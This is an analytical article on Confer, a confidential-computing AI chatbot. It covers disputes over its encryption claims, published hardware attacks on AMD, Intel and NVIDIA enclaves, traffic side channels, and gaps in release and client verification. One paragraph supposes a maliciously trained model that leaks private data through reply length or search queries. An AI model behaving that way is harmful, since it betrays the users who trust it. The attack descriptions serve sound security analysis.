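# Reception and criticism of Confer, Moxie Marlinspike's private AI chatbot

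## What Confer promises and how it was first judged

Confer is an AI chat service that looks and works much like ChatGPT, but according to Confer, only the user can read a conversation. Moxie Marlinspike (a pseudonym) launched it in December 2025 and still runs it. He built the encrypted messenger Signal and co-founded the nonprofit behind it. According to the podcast episode *Moxie Marlinspike on Cryptography, Privacy, and Mass Surveillance (Ep. 297)* (2026), he also designed Signal's encryption protocol, which WhatsApp, Facebook Messenger and Skype also adopted.

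Marlinspike built Confer because people tell chatbots things they would never type into a search engine. In TechCrunch's *Moxie Marlinspike has a privacy-conscious alternative to ChatGPT*, he says that a chat window "actively invites confession" and compares advertising in one to a third party paying your therapist to sell you something. The confessions go into what he calls a "data lake", a company's bulk store of raw data for later analysis and training. He still held this view in the autumn of 2026. *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that talking to an assistant feels like talking to a friend but is really "a huge group chat". The worry has some substance, because in May 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to preserve the logs of all ChatGPT users, including chats they had deleted.

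### The path of a message

Confer offers private inference, which means running an AI model on a server whose operator cannot read the prompts or replies. This is harder than private messaging because a messaging server only has to pass along encrypted messages, while a model has to read the prompt to answer it. Schneier describes the general problem in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, where he says that cloud servers need unencrypted data to do anything useful with it, unless they use techniques he calls expensive and esoteric.

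Confer gets around this by using a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates so that whoever runs the machine cannot read or alter what happens inside. Using TEEs to protect data during processing is called confidential computing. Confer's TEE holds a confidential virtual machine, a virtual computer whose memory is encrypted by the hardware so that the host cannot read it. The host supplies "CPU, memory, and power", in Marlinspike's words, but cannot see the computation.

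A Confer user first creates a passkey, a login credential that stays on the user's device and is unlocked with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. Confer also uses the passkey to derive the key to the user's stored chats. *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did* (Goodin, 2026), the launch report in Ars Technica, prints the few lines of code that do this. The browser uses the passkey to apply a pseudo-random function (PRF) to a value called a salt. The output looks random, but the same passkey and salt always give the same 32 bytes, which are the raw key. A second device with the same passkey can therefore derive the same key and open the same history, while Confer's servers hold only the encrypted text.

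Goodin's description of Confer's encryption is less precise than the code. He writes that the passkey's private key does the encrypting, and he attributes forward secrecy, the property that a stolen key does not expose past messages, to the key's length, which has nothing to do with it. An archive that one passkey opens on any device also can't have forward secrecy against somebody who steals that passkey. The live connection to the server can have it because it uses its own keys.

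Before sending a prompt, the device requests a remote attestation from the server. This is a hardware-signed statement of what software the TEE has loaded, and it includes a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of that software. According to the notes to *Confer Image*, the server software that Confer publishes on GitHub, the client compares the measurement with a signed entry in a transparency log, a public, append-only list of releases that makes a secret release detectable. Outsiders can also compile the source code themselves, which should produce exactly the same file and measurement (a reproducible build).

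If the values match, the device opens an encrypted channel that ends inside the TEE, using Noise Pipes, a handshake from a published family of key-exchange protocols. The machines in front of the TEE forward data they cannot read. Inside the TEE, the software decrypts the prompt and passes it to vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. The TEE then encrypts the reply and returns it through the same channel. Ars Technica's statement that Confer encrypts users' data "in" a TEE is therefore nearly backwards, because the TEE is the only place besides the user's own device where the text is not encrypted.

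Confer's ability to search the web complicates this picture. Any search engine has to receive a query to answer it, so whatever the model writes into the query leaves the TEE in readable form. In *Confer*, a thread on the Privacy Guides forum, a user who went through the code found references to Tavily, a commercial search service. The user was not a developer, and a reference in code does not prove what the live service does. Another poster asked how Marlinspike kept searches private. Nobody in the thread knew, and press reports on the launch do not mention the issue.

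### Launch coverage and early doubts

The press liked Confer in January 2026, especially how little the user had to do. Goodin called the design elegant and compared it to Signal, which had spared people the error-prone key management of encrypting email with PGP. A Confer user logs in with "two strokes" and finds every earlier chat decrypted, on any device with the same account. Gizmodo's *Signal’s Founder Turns His Attention to AI’s Privacy Problem* suggested that Meta and other large companies might one day adopt the technology, as WhatsApp had adopted Signal's protocol. The German technology outlet heise, in its launch report *Confer*, soberly described the passkey and the TEE but noted that Confer did not say which model it runs.

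In Freedom of the Press Foundation's *What if your chatbot was end-to-end encrypted?*, Martin Shelton wrote that Confer "might be worth a try" for anyone uneasy about companies training on their conversations. Shelton advises journalists on security as the foundation's deputy director of digital security. Shelton also pointed to LM Studio and GPT4All, free programs that run an open model on the reader's own computer, without a server.

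These reports are good evidence about how easy Confer is to use but much weaker evidence about its privacy, since they explain the design from Marlinspike's blog posts and interviews, and none describes a test of the server. TechCrunch, for instance, told readers that the host "will never have access" to their conversations, and only further down added that this depends on the protections staying in place.

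Anonymous users wanted better documentation. One on Privacy Guides said the code had almost no comments and the documentation was "seemingly non-existant". Another, on Hacker News, asked for a threat model, a statement of which attackers a system is meant to withstand and which it is not, on Confer's front page so that people could see the design's limits before relying on it. The request is fair even from an anonymous user, since published code shows how a system works but not which attacks its makers chose to leave out. No reply from Marlinspike to either user has surfaced.

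Several specialists have doubted the method without examining Confer. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) ask whether TEEs on a company's server solve the problem that companies say they solve. In *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, Daniel Kahn Gillmor calls the foundations of confidential cloud computing "shaky", especially against an adversary as strong as Meta, whose system prompted the remark. The cryptographer Matthew Green gave *The future of Siri*, a post about Apple, the subtitle "why private inference isn’t private enough". How far these doubts apply to Confer depends on how the systems differ, but Confer uses the same kind of hardware.

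### Is it end-to-end encrypted?

Many launch reports described Confer as end-to-end encrypted, and the phrase started a long dispute. With end-to-end encryption, only the endpoints of a conversation can decrypt it, not the services that carry it. In a messenger, the endpoints are the participants' phones. Signal owns neither phone, so, as Portnoy and Klosowski describe it, mathematics guarantees that the company cannot access the messages. With Confer, one endpoint is the user's phone or laptop, and the other is a server that Confer operates.

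Nobody denies that Signal is end-to-end encrypted, even though the sender does not control the recipient's phone, so some critics' claim that the user must control both ends cannot be right as it stands. A better objection is about who owns the other end. In a messenger it belongs to the friend the user is writing to, but with an AI assistant it belongs to the provider, which the encryption is supposed to shut out. Tech Policy Press' *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?* makes this point about assistants in messaging apps, which users treat as personal tools even though they belong to corporations that control access to the data.

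Defenders answered that the model is the other party to the conversation. In the Hacker News thread on Confer's launch, the user Stefan-H argued that the TEE needs the readable text to do its work, so it fully counts as one of the ends in end-to-end encryption. Another user, paxys, replied that by that logic the ordinary encryption between a browser and a website is end-to-end too, and so is ChatGPT. Stefan-H responded that ChatGPT's traffic passes through web servers and outside infrastructure that can read it on the way to the model, whereas Confer's front servers handle only encrypted data.

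The reply is correct, but the definition still fails. If OpenAI removed every intermediate machine and ran the encrypted connection straight to the computer hosting the model, ChatGPT would be end-to-end encrypted by Stefan-H's test. OpenAI could still read every word, because it owns that computer. In Confer, the isolation of the TEE shuts the operator out, and the position of the endpoint adds nothing to that protection. Stefan-H largely conceded this later in the exchange and called the use of the term for an AI chat "a stretch".

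Stricter critics would reserve the label for homomorphic encryption, a family of techniques for computing on data while it stays encrypted. The server would run the model on an encrypted prompt without decrypting it and return an answer that only the user could open. Both ends would then be the user's own, or "you and you" instead of "you and server", as a poster put it in another Privacy Guides thread, on the Ars Technica article. This is still impractical for large models. A Hacker News user estimated that it takes a hundred times more computation and called even that generous. The figure is a guess, but it is consistent with Schneier's remark about expensive techniques. These critics mostly admit that Confer is useful. In the same Privacy Guides thread, a poster denied it the label but called the TEE "a huge improvement" over a service without one.

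Marlinspike conceded from the start, in his January 2026 post "Private inference", that a server with graphics processors has to be an endpoint of the conversation. According to heise, his reasoning is that somebody has to operate that server and would ordinarily have access, so Confer needs confidential computing. Beyond that passage, no answer by Marlinspike to the people who want him to drop the term has come to light.

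Much of this dispute is about wording, since both sides agree that the prompt is readable inside the TEE and, if the system works as intended, nowhere else on the server. But using the same label for Signal and Confer hides a difference between them. An attacker has to break the encryption to read Signal messages on Signal's servers, but can read Confer prompts by breaking the TEE or getting faulty or malicious software accepted into it. The slogan on Confer's website, "Nobody can access it but you", is true only as long as the hardware is secure and the software inside it can be trusted.

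How much that matters depends on whom the user fears. In a Privacy Guides discussion of a WIRED article about Marlinspike's work to encrypt Meta's AI, one participant suggested that attacks that need special equipment and physical access to the server are an acceptable risk for people who mainly worry about advertisers and bulk surveillance. That seems reasonable for them, but it would be poor advice for someone whose adversary can get into the data centre. The phrase "end-to-end encrypted" does not distinguish between these two kinds of user.

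### Complaints about the product

The sharpest conflict between the coverage and the product concerns identity. Goodin wrote that there is no way to tie Confer's users to their real-world identity through an email address, an IP address or other details. Yet the first users on Privacy Guides found that they could register only through a Google account, and they noticed the irony. Confer soon added registration by email. Johannsen (2026), in *Confer is an AI chatbot with end-to-end encryption*, published on 26 January, still describes an email address as part of the login. One poster guessed, plausibly, that Confer wants an address to prevent abuse of the free tier, but the address is still an identifier. Goodin therefore overstated users' anonymity, since the encryption hides what a user says but not that a given account exists or when it connects.

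Passkeys caused the most practical trouble. According to Goodin, Confer in January worked natively on recent versions of macOS, iOS and Android, while Windows users had to install a third-party authenticator and Linux users an extension. TechCrunch said a password manager would work on either system, but this was true only of some, because Confer needs passkeys that support the PRF function. People reported failures with Bitwarden and KeePassXC and success with Proton Pass. *Encryption key support for Confer.to*, a thread on Bitwarden's forum, reports that on the same Windows 11 machine and Chrome browser, a passkey on a YubiKey (a small hardware key) supported the function but one in Bitwarden did not. A visitor using Firefox 140 on Debian Linux saw only an error message on Confer's homepage, recommending Firefox 139 or later. At least one person who got the error found it gone soon afterwards.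 Another commenter remarked that Linux and Firefox users are the very people one would expect to care about privacy. Shelton advised people with several devices to set up the passkey on a phone first and log in to the others from there.

TechCrunch says Confer uses several open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, but heise could only guess at which ones, such as Llama, Gemma or Mistral. Shelton found the free model "somewhat constrained" and warned that it may decline the sort of questions that censors block in China, which suggests a Chinese model. Paying users can choose others. Some forum users objected that Confer kept its models secret while asking people to verify everything else.

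Some of them also assumed that a private service must fall behind because it cannot train on its users' chats. This is mistaken, because Confer runs models that others have trained. It can use only the models that their makers release, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of their best ones. According to Constantin, Marlinspike thinks the big labs could build a private service if they chose to.

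Confer charged $34.99 a month at launch, much more than ChatGPT's Plus plan. The free tier allowed 20 messages a day and five active chats.

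## Whether the hardware can be trusted

Confer's privacy promise depends on chips made by other companies. The chips have to keep the host out of the memory where a prompt is readable and sign accurate statements about the software they have loaded. Researchers have defeated both protections on AMD and Intel processors several times since 2024, and the number of known attacks grew quickly in 2026.

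### What the chips protect

AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines is called SEV-SNP, and Intel's is called TDX. In both, the processor gives each virtual machine its own temporary key, and the memory controller encrypts whatever the machine writes to memory and decrypts it when the machine reads it. The hypervisor, the host program that runs virtual machines, could ordinarily read all of their memory, but with this encryption it can read only ciphertext. A hostile hypervisor could still do damage by moving encrypted pages, so AMD's chips also keep a table of which virtual machine owns each page. A small security processor inside the chip sets up this table when the server starts and also signs the attestations.

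A client can trust an attestation only if it can trace the signing key to the chip's manufacturer. Each AMD chip derives its signing key from a secret seed stored in fuses on the chip, and AMD issues certificates that link this key to AMD's root key. Intel and NVIDIA have similar certificate chains. Confer's users therefore have to trust the chip manufacturers as well as Confer.

The processor's encryption covers only its own memory, but most of a large language model's computation runs on graphics processors (GPUs). NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. NVIDIA documents little of how the mode works, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed it in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by intercepting traffic between the drivers and the chip. The confidential virtual machine and the GPU first agree on a shared secret, then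 use it to derive keys for the data that passes between them. The virtual machine puts encrypted data into a buffer that the host can see, and the GPU decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. A firewall keeps the host out of that region and hides most of the GPU's control registers. When the researchers scanned the registers, 99.78% of the fields returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values, and NVIDIA has not published what those fields are for.

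The H100 has to hold the data in its protected region in readable form, so it relies on isolation and on how hard it is to probe memory sealed inside the chip package. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confidential LLM Inference* that it also leaves the links between GPUs unencrypted, which matters for models too large for one GPU. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt those links.

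No public information has turned up on who makes Confer's processors and GPUs or which company hosts them. A technically minded user could work out the make of the processor from its attestation, because AMD's and Intel's attestations have different formats and lead back to different root keys. The user still couldn't tell who has physical access to the server.

### Attacks that need only software

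Marlinspike has worked with this kind of hardware since 2017, when Signal began using Intel's SGX to check which of a user's contacts were on Signal. SGX is an older design that isolates part of a program, called an enclave, instead of a whole virtual machine. It was subject to a long series of side-channel attacks, which infer a secret from timing, memory access or power use. In one that Neela (2025) describes in lecture slides for TU Graz, the operating system blocks access to an enclave's memory pages and detects which ones the enclave then tries to use. In 2018 the Foreshadow attack extracted the keys that SGX machines use to sign attestations. Intel repaired such flaws with microcode updates and new keys, but it had never included side channels in SGX's threat model. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, Intel is now abandoning SGX in favour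 of TDX.

Marlinspike's 2017 announcement for Signal explained how an operating system could learn a user's contacts from an enclave's memory accesses, a type of side channel, and how Signal had arranged its lookups to prevent this. His 2026 post "Private inference" does not discuss side channels, and no later statement from him on their relevance to Confer has turned up. Tinfoil, a competitor, published a post on the subject, Drean (2025), *What About Side-Channels?*, and updated it in May 2026. Customers can learn about the risks from the post, though it doesn't make Tinfoil's servers safer.

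SEV-SNP and TDX are supposed to withstand a host that controls the hypervisor and the server's firmware, and such a host needs no special equipment to attack. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) reviews the earlier attacks on SEV-SNP. CacheWarp (2024) rolled back a virtual machine's recent changes to memory. Heckler and WeSee (both 2024) sent it false interrupts. RMPocalypse (2025) and Fabricked (2026) interfered with the setup of the page-ownership table. StackWarp (2026) corrupted the virtual machine's data or diverted its program. AMD fixed the firmware and microcode flaws among these with updates, which protect a user only if the client requires the updated version. TDX has had flaws too, though Gu and colleagues cite fewer of them.

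Shen and Qin's own attack is more serious because it reaches the seed in the fuses. AMD's chips hash the seed repeatedly before they pass a derived key to the firmware, and they hash it more times for older firmware. Nobody can reverse a hash, so an attacker who takes over an old version cannot work out a newer version's key. Shen and Qin used only software to extract the seed from EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. They could then forge a valid attestation for any firmware version.

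AMD replied that it saw no need to act because the attack starts from a flaw it had disclosed in 2021. This is a weak answer because the flaw is in code that AMD cannot change after manufacture, and anyone who controls the server can reload the old firmware. A private inference service can protect its users by rejecting all attestations from Milan chips, but its client has to contain that rule.

Two more attacks on SEV-SNP came out later in 2026, and The Hacker News covered both that November in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). *Mior* (2026), from XCA, a research project that has produced several attacks on AMD's internal data routing, describes how a malicious host can make the security processor set up its table in the wrong place, so that the start-up checks succeed while the real table stays empty. The host can then read and change the virtual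 machine's memory, or forge its attestation. *SKYFALL* exploits a shortcut in AMD's processors, which predict where in the cache a piece of data lies from a short hash of its address. Because two addresses can share a hash, a privileged attacker can pick up fragments of a confidential virtual machine's data while appearing to read something else. AMD assigned this flaw the public vulnerability number CVE-2026-40671.

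### Attacks on the memory itself

Anyone who can open the server can also try physical attacks. Most of these use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. BadRAM only requires altering the chip that stores a module's size. The chip then lists twice the module's real capacity, so two addresses lead to the same memory.

| Attack | Year | Hardware affected | Equipment cost | What the attacker gained |
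|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | 2024 | AMD SEV-SNP | about $10 | Access to protected memory, forged attestations |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | about $50 | Access to protected memory, even after the fixes for BadRAM |
| WireTap | 2025 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | under $1,000 | An SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, secrets from AMD virtual machines |
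| DDRop | 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | $159 | On TDX, a victim's memory and forged attestations |

These attacks exploit a compromise that AMD and Intel made for speed. Their encryption for the large memories of cloud servers always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. WireTap and TEE.fail record that ciphertext and build a dictionary from it, which reveals the keys. The processor also cannot check whether the ciphertext it reads back is the latest version. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits this by dropping chosen writes to memory, so that the processor keeps using old data as if it were new.

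On TDX, they used this to switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, which lets the hypervisor read its memory. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success, and the machine kept running afterwards with its attestation status unchanged. A stricter memory setting on Intel's chips blocks this version of the attack, but an attacker can still start a virtual machine that contains a back door and give it the measurement of a trusted one. Installing the interposer takes minutes, and the attacker can do the rest remotely.

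AMD released mitigations for BadRAM, but Battering RAM bypassed them by making its changes after the start-up checks. The manufacturers have since mostly declined to take responsibility for physical attacks. AMD says in its bulletin on TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), that it plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel (2025) stood by an earlier statement that this type of attack is out of scope.

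Customers often don't know about these exclusions. In Ars Technica's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), the security researcher HD Moore complains that "these features keep getting broken" while vendors still sell them for uses they cannot support. The article also criticizes many companies that build on TEEs for describing the protection incorrectly or unclearly. It predates Confer's launch and does not mention it, but the criticism fits Confer's slogan, which includes no exceptions.

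TEE.fail also undermined GPU attestation, although it did not break NVIDIA's chips. A client normally wants attestations from both the processor and the GPU. In the private chat system in Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), a Stanford project, the client requests them from the AMD processor and the H100 before it sends anything. The GPU's attestation proves only that a genuine GPU is running in confidential mode somewhere, so the client relies on the processor's attestation to know that this GPU belongs to the server it is talking to. By forging the processor's attestation, the TEE.fail researchers passed off an attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own, while running a chat interface for language models without any TEE protection.

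Gu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the design. NVIDIA's confidential mode requires a confidential virtual machine, which holds the sensitive data before the GPU gets it and can fully configure the GPU. Anyone who breaks into that virtual machine also gets past the GPU's protection. The researchers also found smaller leaks that do not expose a prompt. The host can detect when the processor sends certain commands to the GPU, and it can estimate the size of large transfers from how long they take. But the researchers could not tell how well the chips protect data sent through CUDA, the NVIDIA software that programs such as vLLM normally run on, because NVIDIA keeps the relevant code closed.

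### Who counts as an attacker

The need for physical access reassures a company that rents a cloud server and mainly fears hackers. But Marlinspike says that not even he can read Confer users' chats, so the system also has to withstand attacks by Confer itself and its hosting company. At least one of them can open the server, and the manufacturers' threat models don't cover attackers with that access.

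The attacker may not need physical access to Confer's server. They could buy a vulnerable server, extract its signing key, and use the key to make an unprotected machine appear to run Confer's published software. An outsider would still have to divert users to that machine, but Confer controls its own network and could send them there. Ordinary attestation proves which software is running on a genuine chip but gives little information about whose chip it is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. He tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a TLS connection and found that none prevented such a diversion. Confer uses Noise Pipes instead of TLS, so the result does not automatically apply to it.

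Confer's app could accept attestations only from a fixed list of chips. This would stop an outsider who used a key taken from a second-hand server. It would offer little protection against Confer itself, which would write the list, unless outsiders could check who owns the chips and where they are located.

The cryptographer Jean-Philippe Aumasson is less worried and considers the limits of TEEs well understood. Specialists do understand them. Schneier, for example, writing about TEE.fail, treats vulnerabilities in enclaves as expected, while calling enclaves critical to cloud computing. Confer's ordinary users are less likely to understand these limits.

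A better argument for Confer is that ordinary chatbots expose more. Their companies keep readable logs, so one employee with the right permissions, or one intruder with a stolen password, can search years of conversations from millions of people. An attacker on Confer has to prepare in advance and gets only the messages that arrive afterwards, plus any earlier text the user's device sends when an old chat continues. The rest of the stored history stays encrypted, so an order like the one that made OpenAI preserve its chats would yield only ciphertext. To read messages, a government would have to force somebody to attack the server. De Meulemeester and colleagues list such coercion as one way an interposer could get into a data centre.

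The cost argument doesn't cover stolen signing keys. An attacker who reads memory with an interposer has to do it server by server, but an attacker with one stolen key can pass off any number of false servers as genuine until the manufacturer notices and revokes the key. Confer's hardware makes casual snooping impossible and mass surveillance much harder. Marlinspike says that Confer can't read chats at all, which is a stronger promise than AMD and Intel make for their own chips. He could fairly say that Confer can't read them without committing a deliberate and elaborate fraud.

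### What the traffic gives away

Some information escapes without any attack on the chips. A chatbot usually sends its reply in small pieces as the model produces them. Encryption hides the words in each piece but not its length or timing, which both depend on the text. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft trained classifiers to recognise the topic of a conversation from these patterns alone. They tested 28 models over ordinary encrypted connections, and for most of them the classifiers separated the target topic from other traffic almost perfectly. In a simulation with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on a sensitive topic such as money laundering, the classifiers could flag 5 to 20% of the sensitive conversations on many of the models with no false alarms.

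An internet provider or the owner of a Wi-Fi network could do this. So could Confer, because its front servers forward the encrypted messages and can record their size and timing. The method reveals whether a conversation is about a topic the attacker chose beforehand, but it doesn't recover the text. Somebody asking about an abortion or a leak to the press may want to keep even the topic secret.

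McDonald and Bar Or found that adding random padding, sending several words at a time, and mixing in dummy packets each reduced the leak, but none stopped it completely. OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral added padding after the researchers warned them. Noise Pipes does not hide the length of a message unless the application pads it, and Confer appears not to have said whether it does. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) still lists side-channel leaks from word-by-word generation among the open problems of confidential computing. Confer could reduce this leak without waiting for new chips, so its silence on padding is harder to excuse than its silence on memory interposers.

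### Why Confer doesn't compute on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption would make the attacks on enclaves irrelevant, but Confer uses TEEs because they are far faster. Chrapek and colleagues found that switching on confidential mode on H100 GPUs cut throughput, the amount of text produced per second, by 4 to 8%. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that waiting times rose more, by about 21% with a small Mistral model and 27 to 30% with a larger Qwen model.

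The differences come largely from the software. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Asad and Grunseid, who work for a confidential computing company, compared the same machine with and without protection. They found a performance loss of 1 to 3% in a well-configured system, but 30 to 40% with standard software. The GPU calculates just as fast under protection, but each command to it takes about 12 microseconds longer because it travels through an encrypted channel. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands for each step of text generation, a step took 2.41 times as long under protection. Bundling the commands into one reduced this to 1.04 times as long.

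Homomorphic encryption is far slower. Chrapek and colleagues put its overhead at up to 10,000 times, and note that even simple image-recognition networks take minutes to produce one answer. Homomorphic encryption also gives the user no proof that the server did the right calculation. Secure multiparty computation, which splits the work among several parties so that none of them sees the whole input, is similarly slow. Forough and colleagues estimate that both methods make a computation 100 to 10,000 times slower. At those rates, a ten-second reply would take between 17 minutes and 28 hours.

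## Whether users can verify the code that runs

Even a flawless chip only proves which software a server has loaded. Confer's users also need to know that this software matches what Confer has published, and that the published software keeps their conversations private. Confer has designed a fairly complete set of checks that the software matches. Checking that it keeps conversations private depends on people reading the code, and there is little sign that anyone qualified outside the company has done so.

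### From the source code to the handshake

Verification starts with a recipe for building the server's software, which the GitHub account openinertia hosts. The account's name doesn't identify Confer, but users don't have to trust the name, because a recipe that produces the measurement the live service reports is the right one. The build tools nix and mkosi assemble Ubuntu 24.04, NVIDIA's drivers, vLLM and a Java runtime for Confer's proxy program. They produce a kernel, an initial disk image that helps the kernel start, the main filesystem, and the kernel command line (a short text of start-up settings).

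Compiling the same source code twice often produces two slightly different files. According to a talk at FOSDEM (2024), an open-source conference, the causes are timestamps, randomness, undeclared inputs and differences between compilers. Any such difference changes the measurement, and an outsider then can't tell whether a timestamp or a back door caused the change. The talk recommended using a fixed version of every package and building in a sandbox, and it listed both of Confer's tools as ways to do this.

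When the server starts, the TEE measures the kernel, the initial disk image and the command line. The main filesystem is much larger, so Confer protects it with dm-verity, a Linux feature that divides a filesystem into blocks and hashes each one, then repeatedly hashes groups of those hashes until a single root hash remains. Confer puts the root hash in the command line, so the measurement of the command line also covers the contents of every file.

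During the Noise handshake, the user's device checks the attestation's signature and looks for the measurements in Confer's signed log. It also checks that the attestation is tied to the key the server is using. Without the key check, Confer could forward a genuine attestation from a TEE while an ordinary server handled the conversation. If any check fails, the device should disconnect before it sends a prompt.

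### What happens when one file changes

Suppose a Confer employee wants to record prompts and changes one file in the proxy. This changes the hash of the block containing that file and every hash above it, up to the root. Say the root hash changes from 7a3f to c91e (real hashes are much longer). The employee can then try three things.

| What the employee does | Root hash in the command line | Measurement | Result |
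|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the file and nothing else | 7a3f | Same as before | The client accepts the server, but the kernel rejects the changed block when it tries to read it, so the new code never runs |
| Also updates the command line | c91e | New | The client finds no log entry for the measurement and refuses to connect |
| Also signs the new release and logs it | c91e | New | The client accepts the server, which records the prompts, but the release is now public |

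The chain therefore stops a hosting company, or an employee without the signing key, from secretly replacing the software. Confer could still release bad software itself, but it would have to leave evidence.

### What a matching measurement leaves open

*OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open design for private inference, calls privacy guarantees mere "policy claims" unless outsiders can rebuild the running software and confirm its measurement. But a successful rebuild only shows that the running software matches the source code, so someone still has to read that code.

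Andrew Miller's *Is private inference real yet?*, an automated registry of private inference services, found in May 2026 that some models on RedPill, a competitor of Confer, ran on a development version of their operating system. A start-up script installed a key that let the operator log in to the machine remotely. Because the script was part of the measured software, the attestation was accurate even though the operator had this access.

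Confer's build recipe is public, but outsiders can't review all of its software because NVIDIA keeps some of the code that vLLM relies on closed. Goodin's launch report is therefore not quite right to say that Confer runs entirely on open source software, and neither is a poster in the Privacy Guides thread on Goodin's article who says that Confer isn't open source. Even if all the code were public, reading it would be a large job, since it includes most of a Linux distribution.

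Another gap is that the notes to Confer's image list vLLM but no model, and don't explain how a client could check which weights vLLM has loaded. Tinfoil's *Attestation architecture* describes one way to do this. Tinfoil keeps the weights on separate read-only disks protected by dm-verity, and the client compares their hashes with published values. Without such a check, a provider can substitute a cheaper model. Miller's registry describes a case from May 2026 in which a request for a DeepSeek model silently went to a Qwen model.

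Model substitution is mainly a question of honest billing, but a model's weights can also affect privacy. Somebody could train a model to give unusually long replies whenever a prompt contains certain keywords, then identify those replies by the size of the encrypted traffic. Confer's web search would make leaking information easier, because a maliciously trained model could copy private details into its search queries. Nothing suggests that Confer's models do either, but users who can't check the weights have to trust Confer on this.

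### Who may publish a release

In the Hacker News thread *Private Inference*, an anonymous commenter pointed out that a client can't trust a release just because it's in a transparency log, since an attacker could log a malicious one. The client also has to require a particular publisher's signature. Confer's users therefore trust whoever holds Confer's signing key. Confer doesn't appear to have said who that is or how many people have to approve a release.

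A public log also helps only if somebody checks it. *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes a tool that watches the public log Rekor and alerts software maintainers when somebody signs a release in their name. With a tool like this, Confer could learn that somebody had stolen its key. The tool wouldn't protect users from Confer itself, since a malicious release from Confer would look like any other. To catch one, outsiders would have to notice each release, rebuild it and read what had changed, and anyone who used Confer in the meantime would already have exposed their prompts.

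### The web page that does the checking

The client performs all these checks, and Confer's client is a web app, so the user's browser downloads the program that verifies the server from Confer itself. An altered version could skip the checks, show the usual page and send a readable copy of every prompt wherever Confer chose.

An altered page could do more damage than an altered server. Confer's page handles the key to the user's stored chats, so a malicious version could steal that key at the next login and unlock the entire chat history. This attack wouldn't require an interposer, a forged attestation or a log entry. Confer could send the altered page to only one user, perhaps under a court order, and researchers who examined the normal page would find nothing wrong.

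Every encrypted service that runs in a browser has some version of this problem. A phone app reduces it because an app store normally gives everyone the same signed file, which makes it harder to single out one person. Users could also run a checking program that the provider doesn't supply. *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* is a developer's account of building such a program for Venice, another AI service. The program runs on the user's computer, checks Venice's attestation and encrypts prompts before they leave. An independent client like this for Confer would help a cautious user more than another safeguard on the server.

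The notes to Confer's image cover only the server and offer no comparable way to verify the web client. This is the most serious gap in the verification chain because exploiting it takes little skill. Marlinspike does not appear to have addressed it in connection with Confer.

### Who has checked Confer

The Freedom of the Press Foundation says people "with the know-how" can check the code that Confer runs. There is no known report from anyone who has rebuilt Confer's image and compared the measurements, and no known independent audit or professional review of its code. The closest to a review is the amateur search of the code that found references to Tavily. Miller's registry, which repeats its checks daily, did not list Confer in May 2026.

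Confer is not unusual in this. Pyrgiotis put the question to developers at FOSDEM in *Who's reproducing the reproducible images?* (2026). Pyrgiotis works on Dangerzone, the Freedom of the Press Foundation's tool for making suspicious documents safe to open. Dangerzone's *Reproducing the reproducible images* (2026) describes reproducible images as a core defence against tampering. Dangerzone's developers have also published tools to make reproducing images easier for other projects.

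The possibility of a rebuild somewhat deters Confer from running code that differs from its published source. If Confer logged a measurement that the source could not produce, the mismatch would stay on record for anyone to find later. This gives users a reason to expect honesty, but it doesn't show that anyone has checked. Confer could cheaply provide such checks by paying two unconnected groups to rebuild every release and publish their results.

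### What an audit of a similar system found

Trail of Bits' review of Private Processing, WhatsApp's system for running AI on private messages, is an example of what professional reviewers can find. The system uses AMD's SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. Meta hired Trail of Bits to examine it before launch, and six consultants with full access to the source code spent a combined 12 working weeks on it in February 2025. Their report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), came out that August. In April 2026, Trail of Bits drew four general lessons from the review in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*.

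The auditors found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Meta fully fixed 16 before launch, partly fixed four and left eight minor ones open. Two of the high-severity issues were only partly fixed, so the 2026 post is too generous in saying that Meta has patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model. The client still couldn't verify that an attestation came from a chip in Meta's possession, and outsiders still couldn't rebuild the images. A second auditor, NCC Group, reported another 21 issues. According to heise's *Writing Help*, both firms urged Meta to move toward fully reproducible builds, which Confer says it already has.

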